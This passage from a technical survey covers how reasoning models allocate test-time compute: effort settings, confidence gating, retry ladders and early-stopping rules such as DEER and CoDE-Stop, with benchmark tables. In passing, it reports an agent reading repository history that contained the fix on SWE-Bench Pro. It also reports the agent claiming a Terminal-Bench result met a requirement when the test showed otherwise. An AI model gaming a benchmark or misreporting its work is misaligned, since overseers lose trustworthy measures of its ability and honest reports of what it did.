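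However, small errors in estimating *s* can ruin the allocation. Suppose a question is hopeless but the network estimates *s* at 1%. Each attempt then appears to add about one percentage point to the chance of success, and this gain barely declines with more attempts. The formula would rank the first forty attempts on the hopeless question above a ninth attempt on the question with *s* = 0.4. On the programming problems, half of which were hopeless, the method did worse than equal budgets when the total budget was large. Damani and colleagues fixed this by grouping questions with similar predictions and giving each group one budget, so that hopeless questions shared a group with difficult but solvable ones.

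Later methods update the prediction as the model reasons. Zabounidis and colleagues train an add-on that reads an unfinished trace and forecasts the chance of success after 512 more tokens, 1,024 more, and so on up to 8,192. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, stopping by this forecast used 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs at the same accuracy, and 21% less than a rule based on token-level certainty. When they set a high penalty per token, the models also used a smaller share of their tokens on the hardest problems, whereas a single certainty threshold tends to increase that share.

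However, their formula can overstate the gain. It multiplies the forecast chance of success by the chance that the current answer is wrong. For the question that goes from 40% to 42%, this gives 0.42 × 0.60, or about 25 points, when the real gain is 2. The formula assumes that the system can keep the old answer whenever the new one is worse, which is reasonable for separate attempts with a reliable checker but not for a single trace without one. The forecasts are also sometimes too optimistic, which wastes reasoning.

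Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, argue that no single number is enough to decide whether to continue reasoning. A trace with a poor chance of success may be worth finishing if it is nearly done, while a promising one may be too long to be worth it. The benefit of another attempt also depends on how much attempts vary. Suppose every attempt at one question produces an answer with a 50% chance of being right, while attempts at another are equally likely to produce an answer with a 90% chance or a 10% chance. Both average 50%, but a second attempt helps only on the second question, where it raises the better answer's expected chance of being right to 70%. Their model therefore predicts, at every token, a joint distribution over the final score and the remaining length. The prediction uses the model's outputs for otherwise unused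 vocabulary entries, so it takes almost no extra computation. On math problems of mixed difficulty, the method improved accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting with the same or less computation on average.

*Settle* (2026) uses a simpler target, which is whether the trial answer will still change. The method finds the point in a finished trace after which the answer stays the same, and trains the model to end its reasoning there. Reasoning past that point doesn't improve the answer, even if the answer is wrong. This target works for a model that is sure of a wrong answer, but not for one that keeps switching between wrong answers to a question it can't solve.

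It is still unclear how much better these predictions are than certainty. Wang, Tsang and Qian trained a small network to predict whether a currently wrong answer would become right with more samples, using agreement, its recent changes and other features. With the same computation, the network was about as accurate as a simpler rule that stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. It did much better, 69% to 37%, on 16 science questions where a right answer had turned wrong, but the researchers could select those questions only in hindsight.

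On school math problems, a better answer was available later for 42% of the questions the network continued and 0.9% of those it stopped at the first check. On the science questions, it was 47% and 33%. The network separated questions that would benefit from more reasoning from those that wouldn't well on the easier math problems, where most answers were already right. It did so only weakly on the harder science questions, where telling which ones the model could solve would save the most reasoning.

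## Choosing an effort level before reasoning starts

A user picks an effort setting before the model has produced any reasoning to interrupt or trial answer to score, so only the task description is available. If a model could predict from that description how much reasoning it would need, it could choose the setting itself.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five effort levels for recent Claude models, from low to max. The level affects everything the model writes, including its calls to tools such as a search engine, and is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude Fable 5.2, the middle level, high, gives most of the benefit, and max often adds little to the level below it. The same level can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models, so Anthropic advises developers to run their own tests at each level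 instead of reusing an old setting. OpenAI offers up to seven values, from none to max, and writes that the setting "guides the model on how much to think".

Claude models also vary how much they reason within an effort level. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude considers how complex each request is and decides whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. This amounts to estimating *q* − *p*, the value of further reasoning in the continue-or-stop rule. At the low level, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at high it almost always reasons. But Anthropic doesn't identify a certainty signal used in this decision, so users can't tell whether it depends on the model's own uncertainty or only on how difficult the request looks.

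Some models do seem to reason more when a problem needs it. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 visual puzzles and found that the stronger models spent more of their reasoning on hard puzzles than the weaker ones did, without reasoning more overall.

Developers of open models disclose more about how they create effort settings, and Sun and colleagues list several methods. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort word in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalized runs that exceeded the problem's token budget. Inkling's developers combined an adjustable effort value with a per-token penalty similar to the λ in the continue-or-stop rule. Most of these methods reward or penalize length, and none guarantees that a higher setting will do better on a particular task.

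### What a higher setting buys

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort settings on four sets of tasks: competition math (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and 44 software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). In the last two, the model works as an agent, taking many steps and receiving the result of each.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort settings. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, got 75.7% of its AIME attempts right at low and 96.7% at xhigh. But the totals don't show that models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower settings. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

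Many such losses are probably due to chance, because each agent task ran only once per setting. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting. It will solve the task at the lower setting and fail it at the higher one 16% of the time. Fifty such tasks would produce eight losses on average.

Sun and colleagues also analyzed DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when moved from high to xhigh. They report that reversals in these data were about as common as chance would produce, so the results don't show that extra reasoning makes particular tasks harder. Still, a single run at the highest setting may fail where a run at a lower setting would have succeeded.

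The extra cost is much clearer, though the 42-fold difference on tasks that a model solved at every setting was an extreme case. From low to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, the cost of such tasks rose 2.5-fold for GPT-5.6-sol and 3-fold for Claude Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning accounts for only part of the increase, because at higher effort an agent also takes more steps and reprocesses its growing history at each one. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol went from about 15 steps to 28, and from $0.27 to $1.24 per task.

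Turning reasoning off can be expensive for the same reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 steps without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the correct fix instead of working it out. The test environment contained each project's history, which could include the fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its rate at low effort in the corrected environment. Other models still benefited from higher effort there. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rose from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max.

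### Letting the model choose

To test whether models could choose their own effort level, Sun and colleagues showed each model a task and a list of effort settings. They told the model that longer thinking costs more money and takes more time, and asked for the lowest level it believed would let it solve the task. The model had to reply with the name of a level, without attempting the task or explaining its choice.

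They compared these choices with settings assigned at random. This is the right comparison because any policy that sometimes picks a cheaper setting will cost less than always using the most expensive one. A model that can judge what a task needs should match settings to tasks better than chance, but the models had no consistent advantage over random assignment. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks with either method, and its own choices cost only 3.1% less than random ones.

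The test was demanding because the models made nearly all of these choices at low effort and had no record of how earlier choices had turned out. They also had to compare their chances at several settings, which is harder than estimating their chance at one. Questions contain usable information about difficulty, since the small network that Damani and colleagues trained on past successes and failures saved computation by predicting from the question alone. Researchers have also trained models to state their confidence before they reason. Sun and colleagues' result rules out only relying on an ordinary model's quick guess.

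### Ratings of effort and ability

The wording of the question may matter too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate themselves on confidence and other measures, including effort, across 38 tasks ranging from coding to reading comprehension. The effort rating is a score from 1 to 10 that the model gives itself, and is unrelated to the effort setting.

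In the main experiment, the models answered first and then rated their effort, ability, understanding and confidence, along with three emotional qualities such as pleasantness. Effort and ability usually predicted failure best, and the emotional ratings were of little use. On average, each model's best rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort did best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on tasks that required recalling facts.

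These AUROC figures combine easy and difficult kinds of task, but the ratings remained informative after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for separate estimates of each task's difficulty. Larger models also gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the rating depends partly on the model, not just on the task's wording.

Ratings made after an answer come too late to choose the first effort setting, but they could help a user decide whether to retry at a higher one. A second experiment tested ratings made in advance. Six models had to reflect on their confidence, effort or ability before each hard question and could then decline to answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of them.

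| Model | Answering every question (%) | Answering selectively after reflecting on confidence (%) | Answering selectively after reflecting on effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.8 | 27.0 |

Claude was the only model for which reflecting on effort clearly beat reflecting on confidence. The evidence for effort ratings is therefore much weaker when models give them before a task than when they give them after it. Gemini 3 Flash's advance ratings contained useful information, but the model rarely declined a question, so its accuracy hardly changed.

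Neither experiment tested whether more reasoning would have turned the failures into successes, which is what matters when choosing an effort setting.

### Reasoning only when a quick answer is uncertain

A model's attempt to answer a question can provide more information about the question. In confidence-gated reasoning, the model first answers without reasoning, which takes only a few tokens on a short question. If a certainty signal for that answer is above a threshold, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system runs the model on the question again with reasoning turned on.

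*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* gives an example of each outcome. A model answered yes when asked whether a Nike shoebox would be too small for a swan. Its P(True) was 0.99, so it skipped the reasoning, which saved 284 tokens. The model also correctly chose the dishwasher when asked where to put a glass after drinking from it, but its P(True) was only 0.59, so it went on to reason and reached the same answer.

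The researchers tested four signals with three open models on seven sets of questions: P(True), stated confidence, perplexity (the inverse of trial-answer confidence) and the margin (the gap in probability between the two likeliest options). They tuned each threshold on a tenth of the questions, aiming to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy with reasoning always on. The table shows the signal that let each model skip the most reasoning. The third column shows the accuracy each model would have if it skipped reasoning on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

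| Model and signal | Accuracy, always reasoning (%) | Accuracy, random skipping (%) | Accuracy, gated (%) | Questions that skipped reasoning (%) | Reasoning cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 79.9 | 71.7 | 79.1 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 83.8 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 9 | 7 |

The gate clearly beat random skipping, but the share of tokens it saved was smaller than the share of questions that skipped reasoning. This is probably because a model tends to be certain about easy questions, on which it would have reasoned only briefly.

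Results depended heavily on the signal. Margin worked for GPT-OSS-20B, but Qwen3-32B never skipped reasoning with the margin threshold tuned for it. Stated confidence was nearly useless, since all three models still reasoned on about 99% of questions or more. Gating saved the most on common-sense and general-knowledge questions, and little on school math, where the models' quick answers were usually wrong.

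The researchers also calculated how well a perfect certainty signal would do, one that turned reasoning on exactly when the quick answer was wrong. With this signal, GPT-OSS-20B would reason on 46% of questions and reach 85.0% accuracy. This is 5.1 points higher than with reasoning always on, because on 5.1% of questions the model answered correctly without reasoning but wrongly with it.

Even this perfect signal would waste tokens, because GPT-OSS-20B got 15% of questions wrong both with and without reasoning. About a third of the reasoning runs would still end in a wrong answer.

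### Retrying after a failed check

Sun and colleagues got better results from a policy that uses no certainty signal, which they call naïve laddering. The model attempts the task at its lowest effort setting, and the result is then checked externally, for example by running software tests. If the attempt fails, the model starts again at the highest setting.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 83.0% of tasks at its highest tested setting and 88.6% with laddering, which cost 17.4% less. Laddering raised Kimi K3's score from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. All eight models solved more tasks with laddering, but it cost more for four of them, including 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

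The improvement in success is less surprising than it looks. Sun and colleagues calculated it from runs they had already made, and counted a task as solved if either the lowest-effort or the highest-effort run had succeeded. By that method, laddering can never solve fewer tasks than the highest setting alone. Only the cost was in doubt. If a low-effort attempt costs *c*<sub>L</sub> and succeeds with probability *s*, and a high-effort attempt costs *c*<sub>H</sub>, the average cost of laddering is

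$$c_L+(1-s)\,c_H$$

This is less than *c*<sub>H</sub> whenever *c*<sub>L</sub> < *s* *c*<sub>H</sub>. If the low-effort attempt succeeds 60% of the time, laddering saves 30% when that attempt takes 30% as much compute as a high-effort one, but uses 10% more when it takes 70% as much. In practice, tasks that need a second attempt often take more compute, which makes the saving smaller.

Laddering also benefits from a second attempt, which the fixed setting doesn't get. For a fairer comparison, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare policies that all get a retry after a failure. In the table, "top" means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, where "low" means high and "top" means max.

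| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Given the same number of attempts, every model solved more tasks when it started at top effort, but this also cost more. For GPT-5.6-sol, retrying at top effort instead of low effort cost about $12 per additional task solved. Using top effort for the first attempt as well solved still more tasks, at about $73 for each additional one. The best policy depends on how much a solved task is worth, as in the continue-or-stop rule.

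The price of a token should also include the user's waiting time. When Sun and colleagues valued this time at the average US wage, laddering's saving on Terminal-Bench rose from 4.8% to 19.5% for GPT-5.6-terra but fell from 30.5% to 19.6% for Kimi K3. Valuing time this way assumes the user does nothing else while waiting.

Laddering depends on a reliable check, and many tasks don't have one. The agent's own verdict is a poor substitute, since coding agents give similar estimates of success whether they have succeeded or failed. More checking by the agent doesn't solve this, because agents at higher effort verified their work more often both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the external test showed that it didn't. The model's low-effort run had passed.

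### What each method knows when it chooses

These methods differ mainly in how much they find out before committing to more reasoning, and in what that information costs.

| Method | Known at the moment of choice | Cost of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | Results on similar tasks in the past | None per task |
| Model chooses a setting | The task description | One short reply |
| Self-rating before the task | The description and the model's rating | A short reflection |
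| Confidence gate | A quick answer and the certainty in it | A few tokens on a short question |
| Self-rating after the task | A full answer and the model's rating | One full attempt |
| Retry after a failed check | That the first attempt failed | One full attempt and a reliable check |

The confidence gate is attractive when a quick answer takes little compute, which is true only of short questions. An agent repairing software has to complete the whole task before there is anything to assess, and with reasoning turned off, that attempt may take more compute than one at low effort.

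All of these methods also miss what the model would learn by reasoning. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the remaining difficulty of a hard math problem after each step, from "almost solved" to missing a key insight. The average rating fell as the reasoning went on, and an estimate made at the start can't account for that change. A system could instead generate the opening of a trace before deciding how much to reason, since certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranks questions by difficulty almost as well as certainty over longer stretches.

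## Stopping a single line of reasoning early

A system can check the model's certainty as it reasons and stop it once the answer looks settled, whereas a confidence gate decides only once, before the reasoning starts. Most early-stopping methods need no training, only access to the model's token probabilities and control over its reasoning trace.

### The common procedure

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, the version that later papers most often use as a baseline.

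1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait", which often marks the move from one line of thought to another.
2. The system replaces that word with a phrase such as "the final answer is", and the model completes it with a trial answer.
3. The system averages the probabilities of the trial answer's tokens.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, the system inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its conclusion.
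5. If not, the system deletes the trial answer, puts "Wait" back, and the model continues as if nothing had happened.

In one example, a model asked to simplify an infinite sum wrote more than 5,000 tokens, reconsidering its work after each "Wait". With DEER, it reached the same answer in 1,037 tokens.

"Wait" is a sensible place to check because it often comes just after an answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that token-level certainty rises until the model first writes its final answer, then drops immediately as the model writes words like "wait" or "but".

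Yang and colleagues tested DEER on four distilled DeepSeek models, using three sets of math problems and the GPQA science questions. DEER shortened output by 30–43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the 2026 conference version, they extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks, where DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1–80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0%.

Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the token limit on the full traces used for comparison. In the 2025 tests, that limit was 16,384 tokens, and a trace that reaches it may contain no answer. The smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA with full traces, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so most of its outputs can't have contained a usable answer. Any method that makes such a model answer sooner will raise its score.

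Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, 2026) removed this advantage by doubling the limit and forcing an answer from any trace that reached it. DEER then scored 1.0 to 3.7 points below full reasoning on four models. This fits Zhou and colleagues' estimate that the main benefit of stopping early is saving tokens.

### Entropy, settled answers and probes

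Other methods use the same procedure but measure certainty differently. EAT, described in *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025), inserts the end-of-thinking marker at each check and measures the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. Low entropy means that the model assigns most of the probability to a few possible first tokens of its answer. Each check takes only a token or two because the model doesn't have to complete a trial answer.

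EAT's threshold is hard to choose by intuition. When Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues tested EAT on 20 AIME problems, a threshold of 0.1 gave 20% accuracy with about 2,000 tokens per problem. A threshold of 0.001 gave 55% accuracy, and 0.00001 gave 70% with about 10,400 tokens per problem.

EAT can also work without the reasoning model's own probabilities, because a second, open model can compute the entropy from the reasoning text. This works only if the provider shows the raw reasoning, and many now hide it.

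A different approach is to ignore probabilities and stop when the trial answers become consistent. Dynasor, for instance, requests these answers at fixed intervals. However, a model can repeat an early guess several times before doing the reasoning that would change it. In Hosseini and Nawathe's tests, a similar rule called Answer Convergence cut the tokens used by Qwen3-4B by 62%, but accuracy fell from 78.4% to 51.1%.

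A probe can also supply the signal to stop. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) applies one to each intermediate answer in a trace and accepts the first one whose predicted chance of being correct exceeds a threshold. The paper compares this method with a rule that always stops at a fixed point, such as the third intermediate answer.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the probe predicts the answer itself, so the system needs no trial answer. Stopping when the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% also kept 97% of the performance and saved half the tokens. The method is practical here because both sets are multiple choice, and a probe can choose among a few options but can't write an arbitrary number or a program. Some of the savings came from questions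 where the probe was confident from the first step but the model still went on to write that it needed to "recall the term".

### A second exit for traces that are getting nowhere

DEER stops only when confidence is high, so it uses the most tokens on questions the model can't solve. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens when the final answer was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong. Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore has two conditions for stopping.

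The first exit is a confidence threshold that rises with the number of checks *k*:

$$r_k=\min\Big(0.95,\;0.90+\frac{0.05}{2}\,k\Big)$$

This gives a threshold of 0.925 at the first check and 0.95 at every later one, so after the first check it is the same as DEER with a threshold of 0.95.

The second exit counts signs of instability. Let *cᵢ* be the trial-answer confidence at check *i*. The check counts as unstable if

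$$2c_i-c_{i-1}<0.55$$

The left side projects confidence one step ahead by assuming the latest change repeats. If confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the projected value is 0.50, which is below 0.55, so the check is unstable. If confidence rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the projected value is 0.60, so the check is stable, even though current confidence is lower than in the first example. Confidence that stays at 0.50 is unstable because it is below 0.55 and not rising.

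The system then adds up the unstable checks, giving more weight to early ones. If *Tᵢ* is the number of tokens written by check *i*, *Tₖ* the number written by the current check, and *vᵢ* is 1 for an unstable check and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$D_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1+\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\Big)v_i$$

Reasoning stops when *cₖ* reaches *rₖ* or when *Dₖ* reaches a limit τ. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, τ was 5.3. The table shows an invented trace with a check every 500 tokens. The first check counts as stable because there is no earlier check to compare it with.

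| Check | Tokens so far | Confidence | Twice current minus previous | Unstable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.70 | – | No | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.65 | 0.70 | No | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.58 | 0.51 | Yes | 2.69 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Yes | 4.14 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 0.62 | 0.74 | No | 4.69 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 0.52 | 0.42 | Yes | 6.15 |

At check 4, for example, the unstable second check has a weight of 1 + log(2,000/1,000), or 1.69, and the fourth has a weight of 1, for a total of 2.69. The score passes 5.3 at check 7, and the system forces an answer. The score also rose at the stable checks 3 and 6, because the weight of an early unstable check keeps growing as the trace gets longer. Later stable checks therefore can't make up for early unstable ones unless the trace reaches the confidence threshold.

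CoDE-Stop gives early confidence checks more weight because average confidence rose over time even in traces that ended in a wrong answer, which made right and wrong traces harder to tell apart by confidence. The method did worse when the researchers reversed the weights to favor late checks. This seems to conflict with Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' finding that most evidence of correctness comes near the end of a trace. But CoDE-Stop's analysis pools traces from different problems, so early confidence may mainly reflect how hard the problem is, which is still useful for deciding when to give up.

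Much of the second exit's effect comes from the length of the trace. If checks are evenly spaced and a fraction *p* of them are unstable, the expected score after *K* checks is about 2*pK*, so any trace with some instability eventually reaches the limit. When Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues rescaled the weights to remove the effect of length, the method saved almost no tokens. Confidence also helps, since CoDE-Stop used fewer tokens on wrong traces than DEER with a simple cap of 40 checks, at the same accuracy.

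The limit τ also has to match the expected length of the reasoning. The researchers tuned it on 40 competition problems, then scaled it for each benchmark by the average number of checks per trace. For Qwen3-4B, this gave limits of 0.9 on school math and 5.3 on AIME. If a system receives a mixture of questions, this method doesn't determine which limit to apply.

One of their examples is the kind of trace this exit is meant to end. The problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. The model found the correct answer, 5694, and then wrote "But let me check if" 239 times before running out of tokens. It might well have been right if it had been forced to stop and answer.

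Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop reduces token use by 25–50%. The table shows their results, averaged over math and science questions. The token counts include tokens used for trial answers.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Nemotron-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 78.4%, 8,344 tokens | 83.3%, 7,532 | 66.0%, 7,514 | 73.2%, 5,729 |
| DEER | 77.4%, 6,294 | 79.6%, 4,684 | 64.2%, 6,292 | 72.0%, 4,830 |
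| EAT | 73.6%, 6,777 | 78.5%, 6,293 | 62.5%, 6,824 | 70.5%, 5,417 |
| Answer Convergence | 51.1%, 3,191 | 61.9%, 3,419 | 51.0%, 4,170 | 53.7%, 2,399 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9%, 5,960 | 78.1%, 4,287 | 63.3%, 5,848 | 71.3%, 4,622 |

These totals give savings of 19% to 43%. The headline range is higher because it leaves out trial answers and averages the percentage saved on each benchmark, so short problems count as much as long ones.

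CoDE-Stop lost 1.5 to 5.2 points of accuracy. Compared with DEER, it used 4–8% fewer tokens and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate. That trade-off is worthwhile only if λ, the penalty per token in the continue-or-stop rule, is high enough. On Qwen3-4B, CoDE-Stop uses 334 fewer tokens per question than DEER and is half a point less accurate, so λ would have to be above about 0.000015.

### Waiting for the same answer several times

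A single high reading of a model's certainty can be a brief spike. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops reasoning at the first high reading. On hard math problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 44% right with this rule and 55% with full reasoning.

Their method, TRACE, looks at the last five trial answers together. For each different answer *a* among them, it combines the share of the five checks that produced *a* with the average confidence at those checks:

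$$S(a)=0.7\times\text{share}(a)+0.3\times\text{confidence}(a)$$

Confidence is one minus the answer's token entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model stops reasoning when the highest-scoring answer scores above 0.8. Suppose its last five answers to 127 × 46 are 5842, 5742, 5842, 5842 and 5842, and its confidence in 5842 averages 0.9. Four of the five answers are 5842, which adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to that answer's score, and confidence adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The total is 0.83, so the model stops.

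With these weights, agreement matters far more than confidence. Three matching answers out of five can score at most 0.72, which is too low to stop, however confident the model is. Four are enough to stop if their average confidence is above 0.8, and five if it is above about 0.33. TRACE therefore doesn't stop because of a single spike in confidence, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats at every check, and it can't stop before the fourth check. Li, He and colleagues also used a setting with the weights swapped, where confidence matters more.

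On four models, TRACE saved 21–30% of the tokens on math problems and lost 1.2 to 2.0 points of accuracy. DEER saved less in every case and lost 3.5 to 7.1 points. TRACE and CoDE-Stop both use the history of a trace, but TRACE requires stability before accepting an answer, while CoDE-Stop uses instability as a reason for abandoning the reasoning.

### When the model doesn't stop

All of this assumes that a model stops reasoning when the system inserts the end-of-thinking marker. Yang and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B often didn't stop. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model keeps reasoning inside what should be its final answer and then writes a second end-of-thinking marker. Under DEER, this happened in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's outputs, 16.3% of R1-Distill-14B's and 1.3% of Qwen3-14B's.

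The model seems to resume reasoning because it was interrupted. On one set of math problems, R1-Distill-14B never resumed after ending its reasoning itself, but did so about 40% of the time when DEER had cut at least 90% of the trace. On AIME problems, the continuations had a median of 4,674 tokens and contained 22 "Wait"s. A token count that stops at the forced exit would leave out these tokens.

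Koh and colleagues could largely stop the model from reasoning past the inserted marker by increasing its attention to that marker. On the 99 math problems where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning, its answers became less than half as long, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. The continued reasoning had apparently been correcting answers that DEER accepted too early. Accuracy on the other problems rose slightly, so the overall score barely changed.

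### DEER in other hands

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues report the worst results for DEER, which they used as a baseline for a rival method that trains models to predict their own confidence. On Qwen3-4B, DEER cut token use by 55%, but average accuracy across five benchmarks fell from 69.4% to 49.8%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 50.8%. The table separates the three math and science benchmarks from the two coding ones.

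| Model | Math and science, full → DEER (%) | Code, full → DEER (%) | Tokens saved, all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0 → 57.4 | 70.1 → 38.3 | 55.0 |
| Nemotron-8B | 62.3 → 59.6 | 67.0 → 32.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 56.3 → 50.4 | 67.7 → 57.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.2 → 69.2 | 74.7 → 70.9 | 2.5 |

Researchers have less reason to optimize a baseline than their own method, so it helps to compare tests by different groups. Three groups ran DEER with Qwen3-4B on GPQA. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points with token savings of 18% in Li and He's test, 2.8 points with savings of 32% in Hosseini and Nawathe's, and 5.9 points with savings of 60% in this one. The last two results differ even though the groups share three authors. DEER evidently stops much sooner in some implementations than in others.

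Two differences from the original DEER may explain the heavy losses. In the notes to their published code, *DEER* (2025), Yang and colleagues describe Qwen3 models as overconfident. For these models, the code also requires the model to generate the end-of-thinking marker unprompted after the trial answer. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues describe no such requirement. They also returned the trial answer as the final answer, whereas DEER lets the model write a conclusion, which gives it a chance to correct a mistake.

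A stricter threshold of 0.98 raised Qwen3-4B's average to 56.7% and its HumanEval score to 63.5%, but both were still far below its scores with full reasoning.

### Why code is harder than numbers

Averaging hides a single doubtful token in a long answer, such as a program. Suppose the model writes a 50-token program and gives a probability of only 0.4 to the token that determines whether a loop includes its last element. If the other 49 tokens are at 0.999, DEER's average is 0.987 (or 0.981 with the geometric mean), which passes even the stricter threshold. In a two-token number, the same doubt would lower the average to 0.70, and the model would continue reasoning.

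Yang and colleagues point to the same problem. Programs contain many fixed patterns, such as a last line that returns a variable, and the tokens in these patterns have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the program works. They suggest scoring only the key tokens, which would require a way to find them.

Scoring only the start of a program, as Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues did with the first 50 tokens, may make things worse. On HumanEval, the model has to begin by repeating the function's name and arguments from the question, so high confidence in those tokens shows only that the model can copy.

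Forcing an early answer also works differently when the answer is a program rather than a number, because a program still takes work to write. A model that has nearly finished a calculation can state the result at once, but one that has only chosen an algorithm still has to handle the special cases. On the HumanEval test, DEER cut Qwen3-4B's token use per task from 3,495 to 756, so the model was often writing code after very little planning.

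Yet Yang and colleagues reported good results on code. With a threshold of 0.97, R1-Distill-14B's HumanEval score rose by 4.3 points while its reasoning became 63% shorter. On BigCodeBench, a set of more realistic tasks, the score fell by only 0.2 points. They used a different model, which wrote a new program after its reasoning ended. Trial answers to coding tasks may therefore help decide when to stop reasoning, but submitting them as the solution seems unwise.

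### When the marker is rare

A method that checks certainty only when the model writes "Wait" has fewer chances to stop early if the model rarely writes it, and none if it never does. Gemma-4-E2B writes it about four times per trace, while other models in the same tests average more than 20. DEER saved 21% of Gemma's tokens, compared with about half for Qwen3-4B and Nemotron. On school math, where the traces are short, it saved less than 5% of Gemma's tokens.

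Checking more often can reduce accuracy, because each check is another chance to accept a wrong answer. If a wrong trial answer has a 2% chance of passing at each check, ten independent checks would accept one 18% of the time, and fifty would do so 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they checked R1-Distill-14B at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the average number of segments per trace fell from 34 to 10 and accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the saving in length fell from 43% to 31%. They attribute the higher accuracy to longer segments, which leave the reasoning more complete at each check.

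Paragraph breaks are a more general marker than words that a particular model tends to use. All four models that Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues tested write more than 100 breaks per trace, so a system could check whether to stop at every tenth break, for example.

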